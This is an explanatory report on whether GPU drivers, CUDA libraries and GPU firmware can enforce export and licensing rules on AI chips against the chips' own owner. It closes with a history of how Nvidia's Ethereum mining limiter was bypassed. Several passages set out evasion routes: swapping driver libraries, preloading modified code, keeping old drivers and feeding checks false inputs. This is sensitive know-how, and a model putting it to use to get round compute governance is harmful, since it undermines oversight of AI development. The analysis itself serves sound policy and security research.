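# GPU drivers and compute libraries as places to enforce rules on AI chips

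## What software sits between a program and an AI chip, and who controls it?

AI chips are processors that do the very large matrix calculations machine-learning models need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games, and Nvidia is the largest maker. Governments and manufacturers attach conditions to these chips. An export law may limit the performance of chips shipped to certain countries, and a licence may require a buyer to keep a chip at a declared site. A *chip rule* is any such condition, whether it comes from a law, a licence or an agreement.

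Some person or component then has to check that the chip's user complies. The *host* is the server that holds the chip, including its processor, operating system and other software. Checking in the host's software looks convenient because ordinary AI programs reach the GPU through it and the manufacturer can update it remotely. But the host's *owner* may be the party that the rule restrains. Owner here means whoever has administrator rights over the host and physical possession of it, whether or not they bought it lawfully. It therefore matters which component is the *enforcement point*, the one that actually blocks a forbidden use. Tracing a single matrix multiplication from a program to the chip shows the candidates along the route.

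### From a line of Python to machine code

A researcher can multiply two matrices with one line of Python in PyTorch, an open-source framework that many people use to write and train AI models. PyTorch checks where the matrices are stored and, if they are in GPU memory, sends the call to its code for CUDA. CUDA is Nvidia's platform for computing on its GPUs, and consists of a programming language, a compiler, a set of libraries and part of the driver. According to a reply in the PyTorch forum thread *How at::mm works?*, the general multiplication function dispatches to mm_out_cuda, then to addmm_out_cuda, which uses cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for linear algebra. All the PyTorch code is stored on the host computer as ordinary files. Any user can edit a copy of it, or write the same multiplication in a different framework.

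cuBLAS chooses the method. There are many ways to cut a large multiplication into pieces that suit a chip, and the library can draw on many ready-made GPU programs for the purpose. (Programmers call such a program a kernel, which has nothing to do with the kernel of an operating system.) In another forum thread, *Performance Issue*, a user wanted PyTorch always to run the programs written for each chip's own generation, and learned that cuBLAS makes the selection by its own heuristics. On one server with H100 chips the user had found a mixture of programs for three chip generations. The selection is open to influence, though: an article for developers by Nvidia describes a function that returns candidate methods, so that a user can time them and keep the fastest. According to Nvidia's *cuBLAS* page, the library ships in the CUDA Toolkit, the company's package for developers. It arrives as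 compiled code, which makes it hard to read but no harder to delete or replace.

The request to launch the selected GPU program then passes through the CUDA runtime, a library of general functions for launching work and moving data, to the *user-mode driver*. This driver is a library that runs inside the application's own process, in the unprivileged state used by applications ("user mode"), and turns the application's requests into commands for the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Why CUDA Compatibility*, the runtime and the mathematical libraries belong to the toolkit, while the user-mode driver, a file named libcuda.so, comes with the separate driver package.

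A user does not need administrator rights to change which user-mode driver a program loads. Nvidia's *Forward Compatibility* tells users to set an environment variable, LD_LIBRARY_PATH, so that a program loads driver libraries from a different directory, which lets older installations run newer software. The variable works through Linux's ordinary library search, which does not check who made a library. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) relied on the same lack of checks in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of Nvidia's H100. The CUDA runtime and the user-mode driver are closed-source, so the researchers preloaded modified libraries and observed events from there.

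Each generation of chips has its own machine code. So that developers don't have to write for each one separately, Nvidia publishes an intermediate instruction language called *PTX* (Parallel Thread Execution). Nvidia's *The CUDA platform* describes PTX as a virtual instruction set that abstracts over those of the real chips. A translator turns PTX into machine code either ahead of time, on the developer's computer, or when the program runs. According to an Nvidia developer article, one file can contain both machine code for the chips the developer targeted and PTX for the rest. The run-time translator is another library that the driver loads from the host's disk.

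A check inside the translator would therefore miss every program that arrives as finished machine code. It is common for the driver to be somewhat older than the toolkit, and Nvidia's compatibility table shows that PTX does not work in that situation, so the program must include machine code.

### How work reaches the chip

The other part of the driver, the *kernel-mode driver*, has more authority because it belongs to the operating system and runs with its privileges. It sets up the GPU and its memory. On Linux it consists of kernel modules, which are pieces of code that the operating system loads at start-up or on demand. Not every calculation passes through this driver.

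Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, reconstructed what happens. When an application starts to use the GPU, the kernel-mode driver creates a channel for it, which is a queue together with the memory settings that go with it. It also maps the queue, and a register on the GPU called the doorbell, into the application's own range of memory addresses. After that the application's process can write to both directly, and each new piece of work takes the following course:

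1. The user-mode driver writes the commands into a buffer, in entries of four bytes.
2. It adds an entry to the queue, giving the buffer's address and length.
3. It moves the queue's write position forward and writes the channel's number to the doorbell.
4. A unit on the GPU fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to the circuits that calculate or copy.

None of these steps enters the operating system's kernel. Nvidia's design saves the time it would take to switch into the kernel and back for every launch. For chip rules, this means the kernel-mode driver can refuse to open a channel but does not inspect the calculations that pass through an open one.

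The kernel-mode driver records so little that Yan and colleagues had to modify it to see the commands an application submits. They rewrote the part that maps the doorbell, so that the processor would pause the application each time it wrote to the doorbell. During each pause, their code located the queue, read the new commands and passed the doorbell signal on to the GPU. This shows that a kernel-mode driver could inspect each submission. However, they controlled the machine, and anyone who can add such an inspection can also remove it. The researchers tested one chip, an A40, and state that the submission procedure is the same across generations.

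An inspector would learn little from the commands themselves. The recovered stream for a 64-megabyte copy has fifteen entries, which amount to a source address, a destination address, a length and an order to begin. Many commands for more complex launches use internal Nvidia terms that no public document explains, so for those the researchers counted bytes and doorbell signals instead. These counts can be misleading as a measure of work. CUDA lets a program prepare a long sequence of GPU programs and launch it with one call. For a sequence of 2,000, CUDA 11.8 wrote 45,476 bytes of commands and signalled the doorbell repeatedly, while CUDA 13.0 wrote 2,216 bytes and signalled it once. A monitor that measured work by doorbell signals would have recorded a steep drop in usage after the software update, even though the chip was doing just as much arithmetic.

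The owner of a machine can replace its kernel-mode driver, because loading a kernel module takes only administrator rights if the owner controls the machine's start-up settings. Nvidia has published the source code of its Linux kernel modules since 2022, and its installation guide explains how to build and install them. For the Blackwell generation and later, Nvidia supports only the published modules. The user-mode components are the same with the published or the proprietary modules, and they remain closed-source.

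### The software inside the GPU

A GPU also contains small processors, and the software that runs on them is called *firmware*. The most important of these processors here is the *GSP*, or GPU System Processor, whose firmware initialises the chip and manages its resources. Nvidia moved part of the old driver to the GSP. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes an Nvidia note that describes the driver's core, the Resource Manager, as split between the host's processor and the GSP. The two halves exchange messages, and Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on that connection. The GSP communicates only with the kernel-mode driver, so launches that go straight from an application to its queue bypass it. This means the GSP cannot inspect individual calculations either, though it controls who gets which resources.

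Nvidia's *GSP Firmware* states that the GSP's firmware files are stored on the host's disk, in a directory under /lib/firmware/nvidia. The kernel-mode driver passes them to the GPU at start-up. The owner can therefore read, copy or delete the files, but the chip will not accept a changed file because its signature no longer matches. The signature is a number that Nvidia computes from the file with a secret key, and only the holder of that key can produce a new one.

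*Secure boot* is a start-up process that runs only firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the process on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. A separate security processor starts from unchangeable memory inside the GPU and checks a first piece of firmware, which then checks and starts the GSP's firmware. A valid signature does not show that firmware is recent, so an owner might load an old version with a known flaw. *Rollback protection* uses a one-way counter in the chip to block older firmware, even if its signature is valid.

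Counters of this type can use fuses, tiny elements in the silicon that can change state only once. Fuses can also hold secrets, such as the identity key each H100 has when it leaves the factory. According to Gu and colleagues, only one security processor on the chip can access this key. The key makes *attestation* possible. An attestation is a report of the chip's identity and the firmware it runs, signed with a key held in the chip. On the H100, the report contains 64 measurement records, which a verifier compares with reference values from Nvidia.

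Signatures protect firmware from alteration, but they don't ensure that the chip uses it. Nvidia's documentation for driver version 575.64 lists a setting that makes the driver run without GSP firmware. The setting appears to belong to the older, proprietary kernel modules, which do not support Blackwell. It is still a useful warning, because a limit in signed firmware works only if the chip needs that firmware to run.

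A program's instructions finally reach the execution units, the circuits that multiply and add, which run whatever machine code they receive. Nobody, including Nvidia, can change the design of these circuits after manufacture, although firmware and fuses can slow or disable parts of a chip.

### What a rule needs from these layers

Chip rules differ in the information they require, which affects where a check could sit. A *performance cap* limits how fast a chip may calculate or exchange data with other chips. It requires no information about the job, because a lower clock speed or a disabled circuit slows every program alike. A *usage allowance* permits a set amount of work, such as a number of operations or hours, and then requires fresh permission. It needs a counter that the owner cannot reset and a mechanism that halts the chip when the allowance runs out.

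A *location duty* requires the owner to keep a chip inside or outside a given place. The commands for a matrix multiplication are the same wherever the chip is, so they can't show its location. The evidence has to come from outside the computation, for example from the time a signed reply takes to cross a network.

The hardest rule to check is a *workload restriction*, which forbids some computations and permits others. For example, a rule might ban using chips to train models above a certain size but still allow them to run finished models. Both activities consist largely of matrix multiplications. A reader can easily tell them apart in the PyTorch code, but that is also where the chips' owner has the most control. An observer at the queue would see only addresses, lengths and machine code, and would have to infer training from patterns across many launches.

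Rules also differ in whether they require a component to measure, report or refuse. Measuring means establishing a fact, such as the version of the GSP firmware in use, which Nvidia's command-line tool nvidia-smi displays. Reporting means conveying that fact to someone other than the owner in a form the recipient can trust. The nvidia-smi output is weak evidence because it is text from a program on the owner's machine, whereas an attestation report carries a signature that the owner cannot forge without the chip's key. Refusing means preventing the forbidden use, as when the security processor finds a wrong signature and does not start the firmware.

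Attestation alone does not block any use of a GPU. In the procedure that Gu and colleagues describe, the verifier checks the report, and the user then chooses whether to put the GPU into its ready state. That suits the original purpose of assuring a cloud customer that the GPU is genuine. It does not suit enforcing a rule if the party who reads the report is also the party the rule restrains, because that party decides whether to make the GPU ready.

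The table below describes an ordinary Linux server. On chips with Nvidia's confidential-computing mode, a customer can encrypt much of the traffic between a protected virtual machine and the GPU, so software elsewhere on the host can observe less.

| Layer | Where it is | Who can change it | What a check there could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch or another framework | Files on the host | Any user | The model, the data and the purpose of each step |
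| cuBLAS and other CUDA libraries | Files on the host | Any user, for their own programs | Matrix sizes, number formats, chosen method |
| CUDA runtime, user-mode driver, PTX translator | Files on the host, running inside the application | Any user, for their own programs, given a working substitute | Each launch and copy by that application; PTX only if the program carries it |
| Kernel-mode driver | Kernel modules on the host | The owner | Which processes open the GPU, and the memory and channels they receive; single launches only after modification |
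| Command queue and doorbell | Host and GPU memory; a register on the GPU | The application writes the contents; the kernel-mode driver sets up access | Addresses, lengths and coded commands |
| GSP firmware | Files on the host, copied into the GPU at start-up | Nvidia; the owner can delete the files but not alter them undetected | Set-up requests and the state of the chip's resources; not each launch |
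| Boot memory and fuses | Inside the chip | Nobody can rewrite the boot memory; fuses change in one direction only | Signatures and versions of firmware at start-up |
| Execution units | Inside the chip | Nobody after manufacture | Machine code and numbers, with no label for their purpose |

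## Why does a check in the driver or library fail against the machine's owner?

In 1972 the United States Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share computers, including some who would write and run their own programs. A panel of specialists studied how to stop such a user from reading secret files or taking over the machine. The panel's report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), described a *reference monitor*, a component that checks a user's every attempt to access data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do.

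Anderson set three conditions for a working version. It must be tamper-proof, since a user who can alter the check can make it approve anything. Every relevant action must invoke it. And it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Anderson concluded from the second condition that any programs that run without the check count as part of the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small.

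A Honeywell computer of the time, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, failed on every count. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran without that confinement. Treating the operating system as part of the check didn't help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify. Friendly attackers had also broken into it several times.

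All this assumed that the machine was in trustworthy hands. Anderson says that the concept depends on physical security and on reliable identification of every user. The Air Force owned the computer, guarded the room and appointed the administrators, and the suspected attacker was a user at a terminal. Under a rule on AI chips, the suspected attacker may own the building that houses them. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that much past work on chip security protected users' secrets from outsiders, whereas a chip rule has to treat the users themselves as possible attackers.

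### Host software against the three conditions

A check in a library such as cuBLAS covers only the programs that call cuBLAS. The user-mode driver is harder to avoid, but users can choose which copy a program loads. Neither place satisfies the condition that every relevant action must invoke the check.

The kernel-mode driver is better in this respect because every application needs it to open a channel to the GPU. A check on who may open a channel would cover all the programs on a host that runs that driver. But Yan and colleagues found that an application with an open channel sends its commands straight to the GPU, so the check would not cover the work that follows.

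Tampering is the more basic problem. The host's processor stops ordinary users from altering the operating system and its drivers, but the owner has administrator rights and can alter both.

The check also fails the condition about size. It might take only a few hundred lines, but other code in the Linux kernel runs with the same privileges as the GPU driver and can alter the driver's memory. By Anderson's rule, a reviewer would have to vouch for the whole kernel and every module in it, which is far more code than GCOS III had. Attack exercises can't replace that review because, as Anderson points out, a system's security is still unknown after a team fails to break it.

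### Four weaknesses

The owner's control over the host creates four weaknesses. A rule-maker has to close all of them, since an owner can get around the check with any one.

The owner can change the check's code so that it still runs but never blocks anything. The owner can also replace the component that contains the check with one that does the same job without it. Replacing a large component takes more work than making a small change, but the owner may be able to use a substitute that somebody else has published.

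The owner can also defeat a check without changing its code, by giving it false inputs. A check compares facts, such as a count, a date or a serial number, with a limit, and on the host those facts reach it through other software that the owner controls. The GPU isn't a reliable alternative source at present. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), even high-end chips such as the H100 have no sealed log of their use and no tamper-evident way to monitor it.

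Finally, the owner can keep an old version. If a manufacturer adds a check to its driver in June, the May driver still runs on the chips it supported, and keeping it takes no skill. Rollback protection can stop a GPU from running old firmware, but an ordinary server has no comparable protection outside the owner's control to block old drivers. However, a new generation of chips usually needs a new driver, and if the first driver for those chips includes the check, the owner has no earlier version to keep.

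### A limit on clock cycles

A good test case is the sample usage allowance in Petrie (2024), *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, which licenses one particular chip to run for 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that sets a processor's pace. At an assumed 1.5 billion cycles a second, the allowance lasts about 667,000 seconds, or a little under eight days. The licence is a small file containing the allowance, the chip's identity number, a serial number that prevents reuse, and a regulator's signature.

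Petrie chose clock cycles partly because every AI chip can count them and partly because the count does not depend on the kind of work. He thinks this makes the limit simpler to build than the cryptocurrency mining limit Nvidia introduced in 2021.

O'Gara and colleagues divide any such scheme into three parts: a licence, a meter that records use, and an action that slows or stops the chip. The owner cannot forge the regulator's signature on the licence, wherever the check runs, so a check in the driver or library must fail at the meter or the stopping action.

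Suppose that Nvidia put a licence check and a cycle limit in cuBLAS. Before each multiplication, the library would verify the licence, look up the number of cycles used so far and return an error if the total exceeded 10<sup>15</sup>. This fails the condition that every relevant action must invoke the check, because a program with its own multiplication code runs on the same chip and uses the same cycles but never calls the library's check. A laboratory that writes its own GPU programs for speed would escape the rule by accident, without tampering with anything.

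Now suppose a carefully designed kernel-mode driver enforces the limit instead. The driver reads a cycle counter on the GPU every minute, adds the result to a running total and closes every channel when the total reaches the limit. An application can no longer avoid the check by using a different library. This version might work quite well against an employee without administrator rights.

The owner can run a driver that lacks the check, so the check is neither tamper-proof nor always invoked. Even if the owner leaves the driver alone, the running total is vulnerable. It has to survive a restart, so the driver must store it on the host, where the owner controls the storage. Petrie finds that signing such records would prevent simple edits but would not stop someone from restoring an earlier, correctly signed record. He proposes a counter inside the chip that can only go up. His design also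 puts the meter and the stopping action in the GPU's signed firmware, which the host's administrator rights do not reach.

### What evasion costs

No check is perfect, so it is fair to ask only that a driver check make evasion difficult. *Protection of Information*, a set of study notes on security design, states the general principle that a system must be hard enough to break to deter intruders. Host software has trouble meeting this standard as the number of chips grows.

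Let *F* be the one-off cost of developing a bypass for a check, *v* the additional cost of applying it to each chip, and *N* the number of chips. The cost per chip is *F*/*N* + *v*. For a software attack, *v* is close to zero because the owner copies the same files to every server, whereas for a physical attack it is large because somebody has to work on each chip.

These numbers are invented for illustration. A one-off software effort costs $2 million and nothing per chip. A physical attack costs $5,000 per chip, and the example favours it by setting its research cost at zero.

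| Chips | Software attack, total | Software attack, per chip | Physical attack, total | Physical attack, per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $2 million | $20,000 | $0.5 million | $5,000 |
| 400 | $2 million | $5,000 | $2 million | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $2 million | $200 | $50 million | $5,000 |
| 100,000 | $2 million | $20 | $500 million | $5,000 |

With these figures, the software attack is cheaper for anyone with more than 400 chips. If we also assume that a chip costs $30,000, software evasion adds less than 1 percent to the cost of 10,000 chips, while physical evasion adds about 17 percent. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, so a driver check is weakest against the owners who would usually matter most. Petrie likewise considers it most important to block attacks that an owner could apply cheaply to thousands of chips, and worries less about those that need delicate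 work or expensive equipment.

Smuggled shipments can be large enough to spread the cost of a software attack over many chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler ordered them through a shell company in Malaysia and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. For that many chips, the illustrative software effort would cost about $2 million, or $830 per chip, and the physical attack would cost $12 million, or $5,000 per chip.

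The model leaves out the work of adapting the software attack to different servers and driver versions, which might raise its cost. It also leaves out sharing: one owner could pass the result to another, who would then pay almost nothing. Finally, it doesn't count failed physical attacks. If one attempt in ten destroyed a $30,000 chip, that would add $3,000 to the average cost of an attempt, whereas a failed experiment with driver software usually requires only a restart. CNAS similarly argues that a protective enclosure can deter tampering without being tamper-proof if the attempt is expensive or puts the chip at risk.

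A physical attack on one chip can also affect others if it reveals a secret they share. The owner could then use that secret on all of them, which would make the attack as easy to repeat as a software one. Hardware checks are therefore harder than software checks to defeat across many chips only if each chip has its own keys.

### Hidden code and scattered checks

A manufacturer might keep the check's source code secret, or disguise the compiled code to make the check hard to find. This raises *F* but not *v*, and even if *F* rose tenfold, to $20 million, it would come to only $2,000 a chip over 10,000 chips. An owner can also sometimes interfere with a closed component without understanding it, as Gu and colleagues showed with their preloaded libraries. And secrecy doesn't prevent the owner from running an old version that never contained the check.

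Repeating the check in many places could make a chip harder to attack, but it wouldn't give a driver the same protection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building as many as 10,000 small security blocks into a chip, each of which would stop some essential operation unless it received a valid authorisation. An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but here the attacker would have to defeat every block without damaging the chip. If the 10,000 checks were in a driver file instead, the owner could remove them all once and copy the altered file to other servers.

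### Signed drivers, secure boot and the host's security chip

Signatures protect the GPU's own firmware well, but on an ordinary server they don't stop the owner from loading a modified driver. An operating system can reject any kernel module that lacks a signature from a key it trusts, which is a good defence against an intruder installing a malicious driver on someone else's server. But the owner decides which keys the operating system trusts, and whether it requires signatures at all.

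Secure boot on the host extends the chain of signatures back to when the machine starts. The firmware verifies the program that loads the operating system, that program verifies the kernel, and the kernel verifies the drivers. Again, the result depends on who controls the keys at the start of the chain. On most servers, the owner does. Apple keeps that control on the iPhone, where, as CNAS notes, mechanisms on the chip prevent unauthorised applications from being installed. A manufacturer could sell AI servers locked in the same way.

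Even a locked server leaves a gap, because the owner can remove the GPU and install it in another host. To close the gap, the GPU would have to stay disabled until it received proof that its host was in the approved state. The GPU would then enforce the rule, and the host's software would only supply evidence.

Many hosts also contain a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a small security chip that can report how the machine started. As each piece of software loads, the host adds a fingerprint of it to a record in the TPM that software cannot simply overwrite. The TPM can then sign the record for someone elsewhere to inspect. Like the GPU's attestation, this host attestation does not block anything by itself.

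Such reports can constrain a machine's owner when the person reading them has something the owner needs. For example, many games now use the TPM to prevent cheating, according to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024). A player owns the computer and can run any software on it, but a multiplayer game company can refuse to admit it to matches until it receives satisfactory proof of the computer's state. The company enforces that refusal on its own server, which the player doesn't control. Cloud customers are in a similar position if they withhold their data until a provider's machine has proved its state.

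A chip rule can copy this arrangement to some extent. Petrie suggests that owners could use attestation to show that they had installed new firmware, and that governments could make the update a condition of favourable treatment for future chip purchases. A manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty. The same incentives could encourage owners to provide a report about the host's driver. They would matter a lot to a company that buys new chips through official channels every year, but little to a smuggler, who has no warranty and would not apply for a licence anyway.

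An owner who already has the chips, electricity, data and training code needs nothing else from anyone. A training run, unlike an online game, can finish without contact with the outside world. The owner can also stop sending reports. In the threat model that Gu and colleagues describe for Nvidia's confidential computing, the adversary may control the host's start-up firmware and operating system, and can cut off service at will. A remote party would have to treat a missing report as a failed one, which helps only if that party can still withhold something the owner needs.

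An owner who is willing to attack the hardware may be able to falsify the evidence. Bellemare (2024), in *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs*, warns that current trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which a processor runs sensitive code, are not secure against physical attack. Even an accurate report shows only what one server loaded, and it is no evidence about chips in unreported servers.

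### Where a driver check may be enough

How much this matters depends on the owner. *Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes three settings, whose definitions O'Gara and colleagues quote. In a *minimally adversarial* setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. In a *covertly adversarial* one, they will spend substantial resources but want to avoid being caught. In an *openly adversarial* one, they will spend very large sums and don't care whether they are caught.

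A driver check may well be enough in the minimally adversarial setting. For example, the main risk at a large company that rents out computing power, undergoes audits and wants to keep buying chips is a mistake, such as an engineer assigning too many chips to a restricted customer. A check in the driver would catch some of these mistakes, and removing it would take a deliberate act that might leave emails and change records behind. O'Gara and colleagues think the management software that data centres already use may be the easiest way to monitor or limit a friendly operator's cluster, but they doubt that it could enforce restrictions securely without leaving easy ways round them.

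The check is stronger still if the rule restrains the company's customers and the company wants to enforce it, because the company controls the host and the customers do not. This is close to the situation Anderson had in mind. However, a customer who rents a whole server with administrator rights does control the host.

In the covertly adversarial setting, the value of a driver check depends mostly on how likely someone is to notice its removal. CNAS suggests that hardware that keeps permanent evidence of tampering could be adequate where inspectors visit occasionally. Ordinary driver software keeps no such evidence, and an owner with advance notice of a visit can reinstall the original. Unannounced inspections and regular host attestation would make detection more likely. The Malaysian case is a reason for caution about both, since the smuggler was prepared to set up an apparently genuine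 installation to show inspectors.

A driver check has almost no value against an openly adversarial owner. Such an owner does not fear discovery, and bypassing the check costs little compared with the chips. CNAS judges that even existing hardware protections need strengthening before governments rely on them to enforce export controls, because commercial designs do not usually anticipate a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. A driver check can be bypassed without tampering with the chip at all.

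## What happened to limits that Nvidia put in its drivers?

In 2021 and 2022, Nvidia put a limit in the driver for its gaming cards that slowed the mining of one cryptocurrency. This was close to a public trial of a driver check. The cards' owners had administrator access to their own machines and could earn money every day by getting around the limit.

The cryptocurrency was Ethereum. Mining it was a contest in which computers tried one number after another in a fixed calculation, and winners received new coins. A machine's *hash rate* is the number of attempts it makes per second. A graphics card makes tens of millions, so its rate is given in megahashes (millions of attempts) per second, or MH/s. When the price of Ethereum rose in the winter of 2020–21, miners bought so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any.

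According to NVIDIA's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, drivers for the new RTX 3060 card would recognise specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards without display outputs. The stated aim was to get gaming cards to gamers, but Nvidia had commercial reasons too. Smith (2021) points out in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070* that the mining cards fetched higher prices. Gaming cards that miners never bought also couldn't flood the second-hand market after a crash, as miners' cards had in 2018.

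The limit was a workload restriction, the hardest type of rule to check, but Ethereum mining is unusually easy to detect. It consists almost entirely of reads from random places in memory, and the memory's speed limits how fast it runs. Smith says this makes it simple to tell apart from games and even from other computing work, and he never saw the limiter slow anything else on an RTX 3060.

The driver also looked for signs of a mining machine. *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021) lists two: a card with no monitor attached, and a card connected to the computer through a single data lane. Gaming computers normally use many lanes, while miners often used one per card to fit more cards on a machine. Both signs are weaker evidence than the calculation itself, because the owner decides how to connect the card.

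### The handshake

Journalists soon asked what would stop a miner from removing the limiter. Nvidia first replied that nobody could hack the software to remove it. It then gave a narrower answer, quoted in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*: "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver." Nvidia said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's BIOS (start-up firmware stored on the card) prevented this. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia: RTX 3060 vBIOS Prevents Removal of Hash Rate Limiter* reproduces the same explanation from an Nvidia spokesman, dated 19 February 2021.

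In a handshake of this kind, components verify one another before they work together. Nvidia gave few details, but *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the handshake relied on signature checks for the BIOS and the driver, so the card would reject a driver that its owner had edited. The driver still detected mining and slowed the card, but the limiter was better protected than an ordinary driver check because firmware on the card helped to guard the driver.

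At first, users also could not avoid the limiter by installing an older driver. Smith told a reader that every earlier driver for the RTX 3060 had contained it.

### The test driver

Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining with the RTX 3060 held for less than three weeks. In March 2021 Nvidia released driver 470.05 to developers and people testing early versions of Windows. Two German technology sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, found that the driver no longer slowed Ethereum mining on the card. Notebookcheck puts the card's speed at 25 MH/s with the limiter and between 45 and 50 MH/s with the new driver. Nvidia said it had mistakenly included code for internal development that removed the limiter "in some configurations".

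The handshake didn't help because the driver carried a genuine Nvidia signature, so the card accepted it. This was a failure of release control, since no outsider had altered any code or disguised any work. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. Smith concluded that miners could keep using it indefinitely.

The damage was limited because the driver was for Windows, and industrial miners preferred Linux. The check on the number of data lanes also still worked, so the driver didn't restore full speed on every machine.

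Nvidia responded by making new cards reject the faulty driver. On 29 April 2021 it released driver 466.27, the oldest version that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May would accept. A check for "466.27 or higher" would not have blocked the faulty driver, which was numbered 470.05. That driver was older than 466.27 but had a higher number because Nvidia develops several series of drivers in parallel.

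Smith made an educated guess that Nvidia had probably blown one or two fuses in each new chip so that it would reject older BIOS versions. The new BIOS would reject older drivers, and the drivers it accepted would apply the limit. This would be rollback protection that starts in the chip and extends to software on the host.

In May Nvidia extended the limiter to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and called it *Lite Hash Rate*, or LHR. Wuebbling says in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, a post on Nvidia's blog, that the limiter applied only to newly manufactured cards. Nvidia left out the flagship RTX 3090 because, according to Smith, its $1,500 price made it a less attractive investment for miners.

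### The recovery to 70 percent

The next setback came from a mining program. On 16 August 2021, De Maesschalck (2021) reported in DV Hardware that the program's developers claimed a new version restored LHR cards to 70 percent of their full speed. The work had taken them a couple of months. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's mining limiter hacked*, they advised users to stay at 68 percent for stability.

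The program ran on both Windows and Linux with Nvidia's latest drivers, so miners didn't need the faulty test driver or any other old version. The program had most likely changed how it mined, so that the limiter no longer detected the work or no longer slowed it as much. If so, workload detection failed. Signatures and fuses can't prevent that, because they can show that the right limiter is running but not that it detects the work it is supposed to slow.

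Other miners used the capacity that the limiter left idle to mine a second cryptocurrency alongside Ethereum. Nvidia had written the limit for only one currency, so miners could raise their total income by adding another.

PC Gamer relayed a Russian hardware site's report that RTX 3060 cards were disappearing from shops and rising in price after the August release. Renewed demand from miners could explain this, but it is one site's observation during a general shortage of cards.

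### The theft of Nvidia's files

In February 2022 a group of extortionists called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network. The group said it had spent a week inside Nvidia's servers, gained administrator access and taken at least one terabyte of data, according to PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter*. It threatened to sell or publish the files unless Nvidia removed the limiter from the RTX 30 series. AleksandarK's *Hackers Threaten to Release NVIDIA GPU Drivers Code, Firmware* reports that the stolen files included source code for drivers and firmware. The group also offered a bypass for the second version of the limiter, at a price of $1 million according to Digital Trends' *Hackers try to cash in on crypto mining tool for Nvidia GPUs*.

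On 1 March the group also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers for Windows, macOS and Linux open-source "from now on and forever", according to ITPro's *Nvidia confirms data breach as hackers make additional demands*. Computing's *Hackers warn Nvidia to open-source their GPU drivers or face data leak* reports that the group gave Nvidia until that Friday and threatened to publish design files for the chips themselves if it didn't comply.

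Nvidia confirmed much less. In a statement carried in Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*, the company dated the incident to 23 February and said that the intruder had taken employee credentials and "some NVIDIA proprietary information" and had begun to leak it. Outside evidence supports the claim about credentials. KitGuru's *Cyber attackers leak Nvidia employee credentials* cites the monitoring site Have I Been Pwned, which counted email addresses and scrambled passwords for 71,355 accounts. Some of the passwords had already been cracked.

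Bloomberg Law's *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ Hacker Put in Secure Hospital by UK Judge* (2023) reports that the verdicts against two teenagers in a British trial in August 2023 covered the attack on Nvidia. Doctors had judged the older one unfit to stand trial, so the jury decided only whether he had committed the acts, according to The Record's *Autistic teen behind spate of Lapsus$ hacks sentenced to indefinite hospital stay*. The Star's *Teen who leaked ‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ as part of Lapsus$ gang* (2023) says the two stole as much as one terabyte from Nvidia, which is in line with the group's claim.

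The group apparently never published the bypass, and no public test showed that it worked. There is also no sign that the group sold it. A report by the Cyber Safety Review Board, an American government panel, found no evidence that any victim of Lapsus$ had paid a ransom, according to BeInCrypto's summary. The FBI also knew of no sales of the stolen data.

The theft is still relevant to chip rules because a manufacturer that relies on secret checks has to protect them from everyone who might break into its network, for as long as the rule applies. These intruders were teenagers, and they had picked out the limiter as something they could demand a ransom over.

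### Full speed, and the end of the limiter

In early May 2022, just over fourteen months after the RTX 3060 went on sale, a mining company released software that restored most RTX 30 cards to full mining speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* gives a confirmed result for one model, the RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 MH/s, compared with 85–88 MH/s before. Some owners of other models saw no improvement. The newest cards, which had a third version of the limiter, reached 90 percent of full speed later that month. By 19 May, outsiders had partly or fully defeated all three versions, according to *NVIDIA's RTX 30-Series Anti-Crypto Efforts Now Almost Totally Undermined* (Harmer, 2022).

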